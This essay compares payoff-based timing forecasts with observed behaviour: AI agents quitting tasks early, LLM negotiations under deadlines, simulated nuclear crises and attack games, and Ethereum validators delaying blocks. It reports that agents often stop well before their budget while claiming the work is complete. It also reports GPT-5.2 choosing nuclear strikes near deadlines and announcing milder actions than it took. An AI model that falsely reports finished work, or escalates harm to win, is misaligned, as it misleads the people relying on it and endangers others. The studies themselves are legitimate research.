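The runs that Zheng and colleagues studied are a harder test of whether payoffs predict when agents stop. Each agent was scored on its best submission, with no penalty for time used within the budget, so continuing could not lower its score. An agent trying only to maximize its score should have worked until the deadline. But agents ended 66% of the runs themselves, at a median of 32% of the budget. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used only 21%, while GLM-5.2 typically used all of it.

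A hidden cost of working could explain some early stops. Zheng and colleagues analyze this with an optimal-stopping model. In each step, the agent has a chance π of beating its best score, and the expected size of the improvement is μ(g), where g is the distance between its best score and a good score for that task. If a step costs c, the agent should continue whenever

π · μ(g) > c.

An agent with a poor score should keep going longer than one near the top, if improvements arrive at the same rate for both. This assumes that an agent further behind gains more from each improvement, and the records support that. But once the researchers allowed for how recently an agent had submitted work, its current score no longer helped predict whether it would stop.

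Agents tended to stop just after submitting something, even when the submission was no better than an earlier one. In about 87% of voluntary stops, the agent ended by claiming that the work was complete, and only 3% of the final messages mentioned time. For these agents, a recent submission therefore predicts stopping better than the value of the remaining time does.

Stopping early probably lowered scores. For each early stop, Zheng and colleagues looked for other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment and were still going. By the deadline, those runs had gained 4.8 points out of 100 on average. In a second set of records, from programming tasks with a 20-hour cap, the comparable runs gained 7.2 points.

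This seems to conflict with the AgentTime result that more time rarely changes the score, but differences between the tasks probably explain most of the discrepancy. Many AgentTime tasks have a single right answer, and an agent that has found it can't raise its score. Zheng and colleagues' tasks reward gradual improvement, like the open-ended ones on which Fable used more of its time. Unused time is therefore a sign that the agent stopped too early if the task rewards gradual improvement, but that it had finished if the task has a single right answer.

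### Why payoffs don't separate the models

The same graders scored Fable, Sol and Astra on the same tasks with the same instruction, and none gave points for lasting the requested time. A forecaster would have predicted the same behavior from all three based on these payoffs. The value each model puts on lasting the full time must come from somewhere else, most likely its training, and a forecaster has to measure it by varying the request.

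Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that agents may learn to control their running time when reinforcement learning emphasizes instructions about duration, and that timestamps in training data may teach them how long tools usually take. Their experiments don't test either idea. The measurements need repeating as models change. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) already tests newer versions of two of the three models, and the newer versions' timing may differ from the AgentTime figures.

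There is some direct evidence that training matters. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that depends on the clock. If t is the time used and T the limit, the reward is

0 if the answer is late,

f if it is on time but wrong, and

f + r + λ sin(πt / 2T) if it is on time and right.

Here f is a fixed reward for finishing on time in the required format, r is the reward for a right answer, and λ sets the size of a bonus for using the time available. Only right answers earn the bonus, so a model gains nothing by using up time on a question it can't solve.

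Under this reward, an agent that has the right answer gets a larger bonus if it waits before giving it. An agent that answers halfway through its time gets 71% of the bonus, and one that waits until 90% of the time has passed gets 99%. After that, waiting adds almost nothing, while answering late loses the whole reward. If the full bonus is worth a tenth of a right answer, waiting through the last tenth of the time is not worth even a 0.2% risk of being late. Based on these payoffs, we would expect the agent to use most of its time but leave a margin, and to leave a larger margin if it tracks time badly.

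Ma and colleagues gave their model three quarters of the time each problem normally took. It finished 53% of problems from AIME, a math competition, on time, compared with 30% before training. Training it to imitate examples of well-timed answers raised the rate to 47% alone, but following this with reinforcement learning that ignored time lowered the rate to 33%. The fully trained model also reasoned for longer when it had more time, which the ordinary Qwen models hardly did.

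Longer reasoning could be either better work or padding. In one published example, a model with 5.31 seconds to solve a geometry problem found the answer, checked the clock at 1.36 seconds, and noted that it still had plenty of time. It then answered immediately instead of reasoning further, although its training reward would have been higher if it had waited.

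## Comparing forecasts with language models that negotiate or fight under a deadline

An agent that misjudges a deadline on its own task usually loses some time or quality. In a negotiation it can lose everything, because both sides have to agree before time runs out. Researchers have spent decades studying how people negotiate under deadlines, so their findings are a natural starting point for a forecast.

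People tend to settle late when they bargain under a deadline. In the experiments of Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), agreements bunched in the final seconds, a pattern known as the deadline effect. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) describes this effect as far less sensitive to the details of the bargaining than other features of the outcome. It also cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial itself. According to *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (Bannikova, Dery and colleagues, 2020), the 1988 experiments found that giving bargainers complete information barely sped up agreement.

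### Why people settle late

Simple bargaining models predict the opposite, that people will agree immediately. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing $100, and the total shrinks by 10% after each round without a deal. Ann makes an offer in round one, Bob makes one in round two, and after that the money is gone. In round two Bob could keep nearly all of the remaining $90, because Ann would otherwise get nothing. Ann can work this out, so she should offer Bob $90 in round one, and he should accept. If Ann could make a final offer in round three, the same reasoning would give her $91 and Bob $9, but they would still agree immediately because waiting only shrinks the total.

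Delay makes sense under different assumptions. If the money doesn't shrink, a bargainer who can make the last offer loses nothing by waiting until the other has to take it or leave it. A bargainer with private information may hold out to show that its position is strong. Gneezy and colleagues also cite a model in which players who reject an offer can't accept a worse one later, and they also wait for the deadline. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) assumes that some bargainers may be obstinate, so a reasonable bargainer can gain by imitating their demands. Because nobody knows exactly when the deadline will arrive, both sides risk missing it in the hope that the other will yield.

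The deadline effect is the opposite of the quiet period in a war of attrition. During the quiet period, nobody concedes because letting time run out is better than conceding. Late deals suggest that most negotiators would rather concede than get nothing.

Gneezy and colleagues tested the last-offer explanation on 96 people. In the main version of their game, a proposer offered a responder a share of 25 tokens. If the responder rejected the offer, the proposer could either raise it or end the game, leaving both with nothing. In theory, the responder should get 24 tokens when there is no deadline, because the proposer should always prefer raising the offer to getting nothing. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last moment and offer a single token. The average accepted offer was 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute deadline and 10.5 with a one-minute deadline.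 A forecaster using backward induction would have correctly predicted that a deadline helps the proposer, but would have expected the offer to fall by 23 tokens instead of about two or three.

Other experiments support parts of the theory. In *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining*, people agreed earlier when the prize shrank over time and when they took turns in the two roles. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* found that time pressure caused more negotiations to fail, although first proposals and concessions hardly changed. Bannikova and colleagues cite work in which a third or even more than half of negotiations may end without agreement. A forecast for language models based on human behavior would therefore predict many late deals and a good number of failed negotiations.

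### Negotiations that ran out of time

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a language model play a hiring manager and a job candidate. The two had to agree on several terms, such as salary, vacation and start date, and each had a private table of how many points each option was worth to it. Their interests conflicted on some terms and matched on others, and they could also gain by trading one term for another. At each turn, an agent either wrote a message and proposed a full contract, accepted the other's latest proposal, or left for an outside option.

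Each pair of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. To imitate speech, the program deducted time for every message at 150 words per minute, and both agents knew this. The average message was 93 words long and took 37 seconds. In the control condition, agents learned the total time at the start and had no clock. In the time-aware condition, they also saw the seconds left at every turn. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each combination of deadline and condition.

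With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time, control pairs closed 12 of 300 deals (4%), while time-aware pairs closed 97 of 300 (32%).

The control negotiations look like a war of attrition. The agents kept making offers but accepted fewer than 1% of them, and time usually ran out without a deal. A forecaster who saw only these records might well conclude that each agent was holding out for better terms.

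The best evidence against this comes from a version with limits counted in turns. The payoffs and outside options were the same, so any strategic reason to hold out should have applied here too. But with limits of five to nine turns, pairs reached agreement in 98 to 100% of negotiations. In each of the five failures out of 500, one agent deliberately took its outside option. The control pairs also had enough opportunities to agree, since they exchanged 6.7 messages on average and 99% of pairs with only five turns reached agreement. The comparison isn't perfect, because a turn limit also removes any reason to keep messages short.

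The offers were much the same with and without the clock. Final proposals were worth about 19,500 points to the two sides combined in both conditions. But Sehgal and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were 6.4 times higher with the clock, after adjusting for the length of the deadline and the value of the offer to its recipient.

Not knowing how much time was left can't be the whole explanation for the missed deals. In another version, the researchers replaced the countdown with a fixed reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. The reminder didn't include the number of seconds left, yet agents that received it closed more deals than agents with the countdown. Even with the countdown, two thirds of pairs failed to reach a deal. Under backward induction, an agent accepts any offer better than its expiry payoff once there is no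 time for another exchange. Agents with the countdown had the remaining time they needed for that decision, but most didn't use it.

### Changing the prompt and the model

In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tried two more prompts on three models. One repeated the total time at every turn but not the time remaining. The other instructed agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before acting. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, with each figure based on 300 negotiations. Each prompt had its own control and countdown groups because results had drifted since the original experiments.

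| Model | New prompt | Control | With the new prompt | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Total time repeated | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Total time repeated | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | Total time repeated | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | Told to track time | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Told to track time | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | Told to track time | 16% | 14% | 35% |

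Repeating the total time helped two models slightly, so forgetting the deadline may explain a small part of the failures. More surprisingly, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals when it had to estimate the time than when it could read it from a countdown. Apparently it could estimate the time well enough to negotiate but did so only when asked.

The same instruction didn't help GPT-5 mini. In one version, where speech didn't count against the deadline, control pairs closed at least 95% of deals at all three deadlines, but pairs told to track the time closed only 21%, 52% and 60%. Nobody has explained why. Measuring how a prompt affects one model therefore doesn't show how it will affect another, even one from the same company.

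The original experiment covered ten combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the countdown made a statistically reliable difference in only five. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, did best, closing 45% of deals in the control condition and 72% with the countdown. GPT-5 closed 1% in the control condition and 3% with the countdown. It wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning for every message, so a pair exchanged only two or three messages before time ran out. Because GPT-5 failed by negotiating too slowly, its result is weak evidence about whether it would have conceded at the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals under any setting, possibly because it negotiated badly for reasons unrelated to time. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, closed about 31% with or without the countdown.

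The countdown seems to matter most when there is just enough time for a deal. With no charge for speech, GPT-5.1-chat-latest pairs reached a deal in 30 seconds 1% of the time without a countdown and 84% with one. At 60 seconds, the rates were 83% and 96%, and at 120 seconds or more, every pair agreed. In a second, harder negotiation, no pair reached a deal without a countdown, and the countdown raised the rate to between 3% and 5% at the three longest deadlines. The effect is in the same direction, but rates this low are weak support.

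Sehgal and colleagues had no human participants, so it's unclear whether people who heard the deadline only once would also have missed many deals. Closure rates also don't test the deadline effect, because they don't show how late the deals closed. The models date from 2025, so anyone forecasting a newer agent should repeat the test, preferably with one set of limits in seconds and another in turns.

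### Simulated nuclear crises

Agents can also respond to a deadline too strongly. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models lead two rival nuclear-armed states through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The action didn't have to match the intention. Each action had a hidden score of up to 1,000, and the side with the more aggressive action generally gained territory. A five-point lead in territory ended the game in a knockout.

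Twelve games had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side with more territory at that point won. The other nine were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. In a typical open-ended game, its most aggressive action was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward, which scored 175. In deadline games, its median peak score was 900, which is higher than the score for threatening to destroy the opponent's cities. It used tactical nuclear weapons or something more severe in every deadline game and in 17% of the open-ended ones.

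End-of-game reasoning can explain this. A player who is behind on the last turn will lose by doing nothing. By the three-outcome rule, any chance of winning then justifies escalation, unless the player also cares about the harm a nuclear attack would do. With many turns left, restraint is worth more because the player may still recover by safer means. In one game over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15 of 15, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover," and chose a limited nuclear strike, after which it won.

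Its opponents didn't foresee this. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to a knockout and expected GPT-5.2 to go no further than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini made a similar mistake on turn 19 of a 20-turn game, when it cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. GPT-5.2 was losing and reasoned about the deadline, while its opponents kept predicting from its past behavior. A human forecaster who relied on GPT-5.2's record of restraint would have made the same error.

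Half of the 12 deadline games ended within two turns of the limit, which resembles the deadline effect in bargaining, and the other half ended in knockouts well before it. The limit itself explains little of the late bunching, since by Payne's count 11 of the 12 games ended in a knockout. If both sides had reasoned backward from the deadline, the leader would have expected a desperate last move and acted to prevent it, so last-minute reversals should have been rare. The late endings are consistent with players who respond to a deadline only when it is close.

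### How much the crisis games can show

Twenty-one games is a small sample. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins falling among its eight deadline games. But that calculation doesn't account for the opponents. GPT-5.2 played Claude, the strongest player, in three of its four open-ended games and three of its eight deadline games. It lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three with deadlines, which still suggests a real change. That record is uncertain, because Payne credits Claude in a footnote with winning a deadline game against GPT-5.2.

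A larger problem is that no scenario appeared in both groups. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario, and some of the deadline scenarios directly encouraged escalation. Players were told in one that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation," and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was the destruction of their regime. One game in the first of these scenarios ended in all-out nuclear war on turn 5 of 15, too early for the deadline to be a good explanation.

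The mineral-rights scenario is cleaner evidence because it had a winner-takes-all deadline without any push toward a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 won both of its games in that scenario. A proper test would run it with and without the deadline and change nothing else.

Even the open-ended games had a limit of 40 turns, and the models knew this. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game reached that limit. One side slowly lost ground, but neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. If knowing about a last turn were enough to provoke a gamble, the losing side should have gambled on turn 40, as GPT-5.2 did on turn 15 against Claude. It didn't, so something else in the deadline scenarios must have mattered too. The prompts may have made the limit more prominent, or the stakes may have seemed higher.

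The program also simulated accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the program would raise the action by one to three steps. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised a lesser action it had chosen. Forecasts of what a model will choose should therefore be based on its original choices. Accidents may also have affected who won, since more aggressive actions usually gained more territory.

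### When both sides know the last round

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* comes closer to the test that Payne's tournament lacks, because it compares two versions of a game that differ only in what the agents know about when it ends. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes are attacking a peaceful rival, shared peace, a mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ends the game, which otherwise stops after ten periods. In one version the agents knew this limit, and in the other they knew only that the number of periods was unknown. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet each played 20 games per version against copies of themselves.

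When the models did not know when the game would end, 52 of 80 games (65%) ended in an attack, compared with all 80 when they did know. Sonnet went from no attacks in its 20 games to an attack in every one.

This is what end-of-game reasoning predicts. No periods follow the tenth, so an agent does better by attacking then, whatever its rival does. If both will attack in period ten, an agent gains less from restraint in period nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Some models wrote out this argument before they chose. It appeared in 27% of their private notes if they knew when the game would end and in 1% if they didn't.

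The timing of attacks fits the forecast less well. Full backward induction predicts an attack in period one, and 60 of the 80 games with a known end finished in that period. But 51 of the games with an unknown end also finished then, even though the agents had no last period to reason from. Revealing the limit added 28 attacks, of which only nine were in period one and 19 came after a peaceful start. The agents weren't simply waiting for the last moment to attack either, since only one of the 80 games stayed peaceful until period ten.

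The conclusion that agents should attack at once also depends on payoffs missing from the prompt, which ranked the outcomes without giving numbers and didn't specify whether agents earn something in every peaceful period. Suppose they do, and an agent gets 5 for attacking a peaceful rival, 4 for a peaceful period, 2 for a mutual attack and 0 for being attacked. An agent that attacks a peaceful rival in period nine gets 5, and the game ends. If it waits, it gets 4 and then 2 from a mutual attack in period ten, for a total of 6. Under these payoffs, peace until the last period is an equilibrium. An attack in period one is also an equilibrium, because an agent that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. If only the final outcome counts, the case for attacking at once holds for any numbers that fit the prompt's ranking.

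So the risk of being attacked first could explain many of the early attacks, even without any reasoning about period ten. GPT-5 often gave this reason in games with an unknown end, noting that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst outcome. A researcher could separate the two explanations by removing the advantage of striking first, or by stating the payoffs in numbers and varying them.

These agents responded strongly to limits they could count. Each prompt gave the current period, so an agent that knew there were ten could work out how many were left. The turn limits in the hiring negotiations and the deadlines in the crisis games worked the same way. Agents routinely ignored only the limit given in seconds. Knowing when the interaction would end made negotiators more likely to agree and the other agents more likely to attack. This fits the payoffs, since at the last turn a negotiator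 gains by accepting a decent offer and a player in the attack game gains by striking.

### When the end is random

If a game may end after any round, players can't reason backward from a known last round. The chance of another round then works like a discount factor, because an agent that harms its partner now has less to lose when the game is less likely to continue.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. The chance was 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament, and the models were given this figure. In each round, two players who cooperated earned 3 points each, and two who defected earned 1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing.

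A short calculation gives the forecast. Let p be the chance of ending, and suppose the opponent cooperates until somebody defects and never again after that. An agent that always cooperates can expect 3/p points in total. One that defects from the start can expect

5 + (1 − p)/p.

Cooperation gives a higher payoff when p is below one half, so an agent facing this opponent should cooperate when p is 10% or 25% and defect when it is 75%.

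Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much like this. It cooperated in 85% of its moves when the chance of ending was 10%, 77% when it was 25%, and 2% when it was 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves at the same three settings, so it became more cooperative when cooperation was no longer worthwhile. Players with higher scores got more copies in the next phase of the tournament. At 75%, Gemini grew from two of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase.

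Three quarters of the matches in the 75% condition lasted a single round, so the rates there mainly measure how each model opened against an opponent it knew nothing about. Other players' behavior is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the models. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and they used small models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Knowing who developed a newer model doesn't help predict how it will behave. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, was the most aggressive player in the attack game, where 96% of its games ended in war across all the versions tested.

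## Comparing forecasts with Ethereum validators that delay their blocks

The players in the negotiation and crisis experiments competed for points, and it was often unclear how much they cared about the points. On Ethereum, a public network that keeps a shared record of transactions, the payoffs are money and anyone can measure the timing, so it is a good place to test a timing model. However, its players are people and companies running software, not trained AI agents. They can change the software's timing if they think a delay will earn them more.

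### How validators take turns

Validators are the computers that maintain Ethereum's record. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots. In each slot, the protocol picks one validator to propose a block, which is a batch of transactions, and thousands of others to vote on it. Under the honest rule, the proposer releases its block at the start of the slot. Voters vote as soon as they receive a valid block. If none has arrived 4 seconds into the slot, they vote for the previous block.

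If too few voters support a block, the next proposer can drop it from the record, and its proposer then earns nothing. *Timing Games* (Schwarz-Schilling and Neuder, 2023) puts the required share of votes at 40%.

A later block can be worth more because users keep submitting transactions. Whoever assembles a block can profit by choosing which transactions to include and in what order. This profit is called maximal extractable value (MEV). Most proposers leave the assembly to specialist builders, who bid for the job through intermediaries called relays. The proposer asks the relays for the highest bid and signs it, and the relay then publishes the block. A proposer plays a timing game by waiting longer before asking for the bid.

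Ethereum's earlier system was closer to a pre-emption game, because a miner who held back a block could lose to a competitor. Now only one validator may propose in each slot, so choosing when to release a block is mostly an optimal stopping problem.

### What another second is worth

In *Time is Money*, Schwarz-Schilling, Saleh and colleagues (2023) model a proposer that earns

α + μ × (time since the last accepted block)

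if its block is accepted, and nothing otherwise. Here α is a fixed reward and μ is the extra value that builds up each second. The proposer gains by waiting until just before too many voters would miss the block.

The same trade-off can be written for each moment of delay. Let A be the value of a block released at 0 seconds, and P(d) the chance that a block released d seconds late is accepted. The expected payoff is (A + μd) × P(d), so the proposer should keep waiting while

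μ × P(d) > −P′(d) × (A + μd).

The left side is the value gained per second, multiplied by the chance of collecting it. The right side is the rate at which the chance of acceptance falls, multiplied by everything the proposer would lose.

Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues estimated μ from builders' bids at 0.0065 ETH per second (ETH is Ethereum's currency). For A, *Time Moves Faster When There is Nothing You Anticipate* (Öz, Kraner and colleagues, 2023) gives medians of 0.048 ETH from MEV and 0.034 ETH from the protocol's reward, which add up to 0.082 ETH. Waiting one second raises the total to 0.0885 ETH, which is worthwhile unless it reduces the block's chance of acceptance by more than 7.3%. For the fourth second, the limit is 6.0%, because the proposer already has more to lose.

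In Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues' data, blocks signed within the first two seconds kept nearly all their votes. After that, the share of votes fell steeply, and many blocks got less than half. A profit-seeking proposer should therefore have signed at about two seconds or slightly later. Delaying by two seconds would have earned it an estimated 0.013 ETH (16%) more than releasing the block at once.

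This gain comes out of the next proposer's revenue. If one block is two seconds late and the next is on time, the late block collects 14 seconds' worth of transactions and the next collects 10. If every block is two seconds late, each again covers 12 seconds and no proposer is better off. Schwarz-Schilling and Neuder compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, since each proposer gains by delaying, regardless of what the others do.

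*Time is Money* proves that any moment in the slot can be an equilibrium release time, so the payoffs alone don't determine when blocks will appear. Voters are paid only if they agree with the majority. If they all refuse blocks released at any time other than, say, 7 seconds, no single voter gains by accepting such a block, and proposers have to release at 7 seconds. A forecaster therefore also has to know that Ethereum's standard software votes at 4 seconds. The proof assumes that voters respond to the exact release time, whereas real voters see only when a block reaches them.

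### Profitable but not yet practiced

Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues studied bids from one large relay in March and April 2023, covering just under 185,000 slots. Proposers signed the winning bid about 0.77 seconds into the slot, well before the two seconds one would predict from the payoffs.

Even this delay was mostly unintentional. In a smaller sample, the median proposer took 0.42 seconds to return a signature after receiving a bid, which accounted for about three quarters of the delay. A proposer holding out for a higher bid would wait before requesting one, because waiting after it has received the bid can't raise the price. Validators run by the exchanges Coinbase and Kraken signed later than most, and the researchers suggest that the exchanges' more elaborate security systems slowed them down.

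Öz and colleagues reached the same conclusion from 12,500 slots in late March 2023. They estimated the value of delay at 0.0057 ETH per second, close to the other study's figure. In 94% of blocks, the winning bid arrived before the slot's highest bid, typically by one second. Proposers missed out on a total of 931 ETH because the highest bids came too late.

The 931 ETH total makes waiting look more attractive than it usually was. The median amount missed per early block was only 0.001 ETH, but the average was about 0.12 ETH, so a small number of very valuable blocks made up most of the total. Proposers also couldn't have known in advance which bid would be the highest, so the total is an upper limit that no real waiting strategy would have reached.

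### How risky delay was

Öz and colleagues found only 28 dropped blocks in the 12,500 slots, or 0.22%. Half of these came through the auction. The winning bids for dropped blocks arrived at a median of 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for surviving blocks, but 130 surviving blocks had winning bids that arrived later than 1.1 seconds.

If seven of the 14 dropped auction blocks were later than the median, then seven of 137 late blocks were lost, so the risk was roughly 5%. That estimate is probably too high, because the dropped blocks came from more relays than the surviving ones. Many late blocks also came from validators with slow connections, so a well-connected operator that waited on purpose would have faced less risk. Even 5% is below the 7.3% limit for a one-second delay, which supports the conclusion that waiting would have been profitable.

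Enforcement was also weak. Öz and colleagues identified 23 blocks that the next proposer could have dropped, each with less than 40% of the votes, and all of them stayed in the chain.

They also simulated a network of 128 validators, varying the share that always released their blocks late and the length of the delay. The number of blocks lost did not rise significantly until the delay exceeded about nine seconds, which is the 12-second slot minus the three seconds that messages took on average. Making more than half of the validators delay had little further effect.

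Nine seconds is probably too long for the real network. Konstantopoulos and Neuder (2023) explain that proposers could once publish well after the voting time without loss, as long as the next proposer saw the block before building its own. Ethereum's developers then introduced "honest reorgs," which let the next proposer drop a late block that has few votes. According to Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues, this effectively gives proposers a deadline of 4 seconds. Each simulation run also covered only 1,000 seconds, or about 83 slots.

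### Operators that now propose late

By late 2023, some operators had begun to delay blocks deliberately. In a call that dataalways transcribed, Schwarz-Schilling said that proposers were starting to play timing games, delaying blocks to earn more MEV.

The clearest case is Kiln, a company that operates validators. *On Attestations, Block Propagation, and Timing Games* shows that Kiln proposed its blocks later and later, reaching 3 to 3.5 seconds into the slot by August 2024. About 32,000 validators vote in each slot, and roughly 10% of them voted for the wrong block when Kiln proposed.

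The analysis doesn't report how often Kiln lost a block, so we can't tell whether the delay was profitable, but we can estimate the break-even point from the earlier figures. At 0.0065 ETH per second, waiting 3.25 seconds adds 0.021 ETH to a block worth 0.082 ETH. The delay is therefore profitable if Kiln loses fewer than about one block in five because of it. Losses that high seem unlikely, since on average 90% of voters still supported Kiln's blocks and only 40% were needed.

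The result depends heavily on how much value a block gains per second of delay. *Let Leaders Play Games* (Rasheed, Desai and Gujar, 2026) found that, in a later sample of about 30,600 blocks, block value grew by only 3% per second after the start of the slot. If that rate applies to the 0.048 ETH from MEV, delaying would increase Kiln's earnings only if it lost fewer than about one block in 19 as a result.

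Kiln's timing may also reflect limits set by relays, in addition to the voters' deadline. Schwarz-Schilling and Neuder describe default relay settings that refuse requests for bids after 3 seconds into the slot and signed bids after 4. Kiln's blocks, published at 3 to 3.5 seconds, are about as late as these settings allow. A forecaster who considered only the votes might have predicted a later time.

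Kiln also controls many voters. When the network dropped a late Kiln block, more than 10% of Kiln's voters had supported it, while most operators' voters correctly supported the previous block. Kiln and the exchange Binance were also the only operators whose voters did better than usual on Kiln's blocks. These results don't prove coordination because, according to the analysis, Kiln's machines may just be close together or well connected. Still, an operator that can rely on its own voters faces less risk from delay than the proposer in the one-proposer model.

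More recent data cover many more operators but in less detail. ethPandaOps' *Timing Games* (2026) scored 453 operators by the median arrival time of their blocks during a week in January 2026. Eighteen were more than two standard deviations later than average. Of the operators with enough blocks to appear in the paper's main list, only Revolut and Kelp were that late.

These scores are weak evidence about strategy. If they followed a bell curve, about ten of the 453 operators would be this late anyway. The scores are also relative, so they wouldn't change if every operator began waiting an extra second. They don't show how many seconds late the blocks were or how many blocks were lost.

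### Telling strategy from a slow connection

Schwarz-Schilling and Neuder give an example of how hard it is to prove intent. Bob, an honest validator in Australia, asks a relay in the United States for a bid at 0 seconds. Because of the distance, his block comes out at 0.6 seconds. Charlie is close to the relay but waits half a second before asking, so his block comes out at almost the same time as Bob's.

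beaconcha.in's *MEV Timing Games*, a guide to the website's public timing data, labels a block as a timing game if the proposer committed to its bid after 1.2 seconds, and as an aggressive one after 2.6 seconds. It warns that many delays just over the first line are accidental. A consistent record near 3 seconds is much better evidence of a deliberate choice, particularly if an operator's blocks have been getting later, as Kiln's did.

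### Why practice lagged behind the incentive

A forecast based on payoffs alone would have been wrong in early 2023 and much more accurate a year or two later. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues suggest that proposers either didn't know they could profit by delaying or were following a social norm against it. The researchers expected neither the lack of awareness nor the norm to last.

The standard software probably mattered too. It requests a bid at 0 seconds, so an operator has to modify it to delay deliberately. Many validators may never have chosen when to request a bid.

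For a small operator, the gain from delaying blocks may have been too small to justify the effort. Each validator votes once every 32 slots, so 32,000 votes per slot implies about a million validators, each proposing a block about once every 142 days. At the 2023 values, delaying those blocks by two seconds would earn a validator's owner about 0.03 ETH more a year. A company with thousands of validators can spread the cost of modifying and testing the software over many blocks, which would explain why professional operators began delaying first. beaconcha.in estimates the gain for sophisticated operators at about 1 to 2% of their yearly return.

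No one has tested these explanations against each other. They suggest that forecasters consider who would have to change the default behavior and how much that person would gain over a year, as well as how much one delay is worth.

### Paying more for faster blocks

A protocol can offset the value of waiting with a reward that falls the longer a validator waits. Alpturer, Babel and Saraf (2025), in *Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols*, work out such a scheme for networks where the next round starts as soon as enough votes arrive. In these networks, a delay slows everyone's future rewards, so validators as a group would do better by proposing promptly, even though each one gains by delaying its own block.

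In their scheme, the block reward for a round that takes x seconds is

B(x) = b₀ − bx,

and it reaches zero when the round times out. Delay stops paying if the reward falls faster than MEV grows, so b must be greater than μ. The reward for an instant block, b₀, must then be greater than μ multiplied by the timeout.

Using Ethereum's figures and a 12-second timeout, Alpturer and colleagues calculate that the proposer's top reward, b₀, must exceed 0.078 ETH. Öz and colleagues found that proposers received only 0.034 ETH per block, so the top reward would have to more than double. Alpturer and colleagues consider this feasible because Ethereum's total reward per block is much larger, but that total includes payments to voters. If the reward reached zero at 4 seconds instead of 12, a top reward of just over 0.026 ETH would be enough.

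Either version could still fail on unusually valuable blocks, because the slope has to be greater than the gain from waiting. In one block that Öz and colleagues studied, the highest bid was 7.61 ETH above the winning one. A proposer that could see the higher bid coming would not give up that much for a reward of this size.

The scheme also has to measure how long each proposer took, and proposers could falsify their own timestamps. Alpturer and colleagues propose that every validator report the time between receiving the previous block and receiving the new one. The protocol sorts the reports and uses one partway up the list, for example the 67th smallest of 100. With that setting, a group with less than a third of the validators can't hide a member's delay by reporting zero.

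Validators can only report on other proposers' blocks, so a lone validator gains nothing by lying or by reporting accurately. The proof shows that honest reporting is an equilibrium, but not that validators have a positive reason to choose it.

The analysis also assumes that clocks run at the same speed, that someone combines the reports honestly, and that every proposer collects all the available MEV. These assumptions simplify the analysis but would be harder to satisfy in a working system. It further assumes that proposers know exactly how long they can wait without losing the block. This works against the scheme, so the result is stronger because proposers still prefer not to wait.

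Larger groups are harder to rule out. Alpturer and colleagues argue informally that alliances of between one third and two thirds of validators would be unstable, but they offer no argument against a single owner of that size. For alliances of more than two thirds, their proof that many members would rather leave applies only if most validators' rounds take no more than a seventh of the timeout. Elsewhere they call half-second rounds with a 2.5-second timeout reasonable, but such rounds would take a fifth of the timeout and so would not meet this condition.

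Rewarding speed also favors validators with good connections. Alpturer and colleagues measure unfairness by how much more the best-connected validator earns than the worst-connected one. In two simple network models, unfairness was up to 8% worse under their scheme than when everyone delays. In a simulation of 100 validators in cities around the world, it was only slightly worse. The increase seems modest, though it hurts the home validators that Ethereum's designers want to keep.

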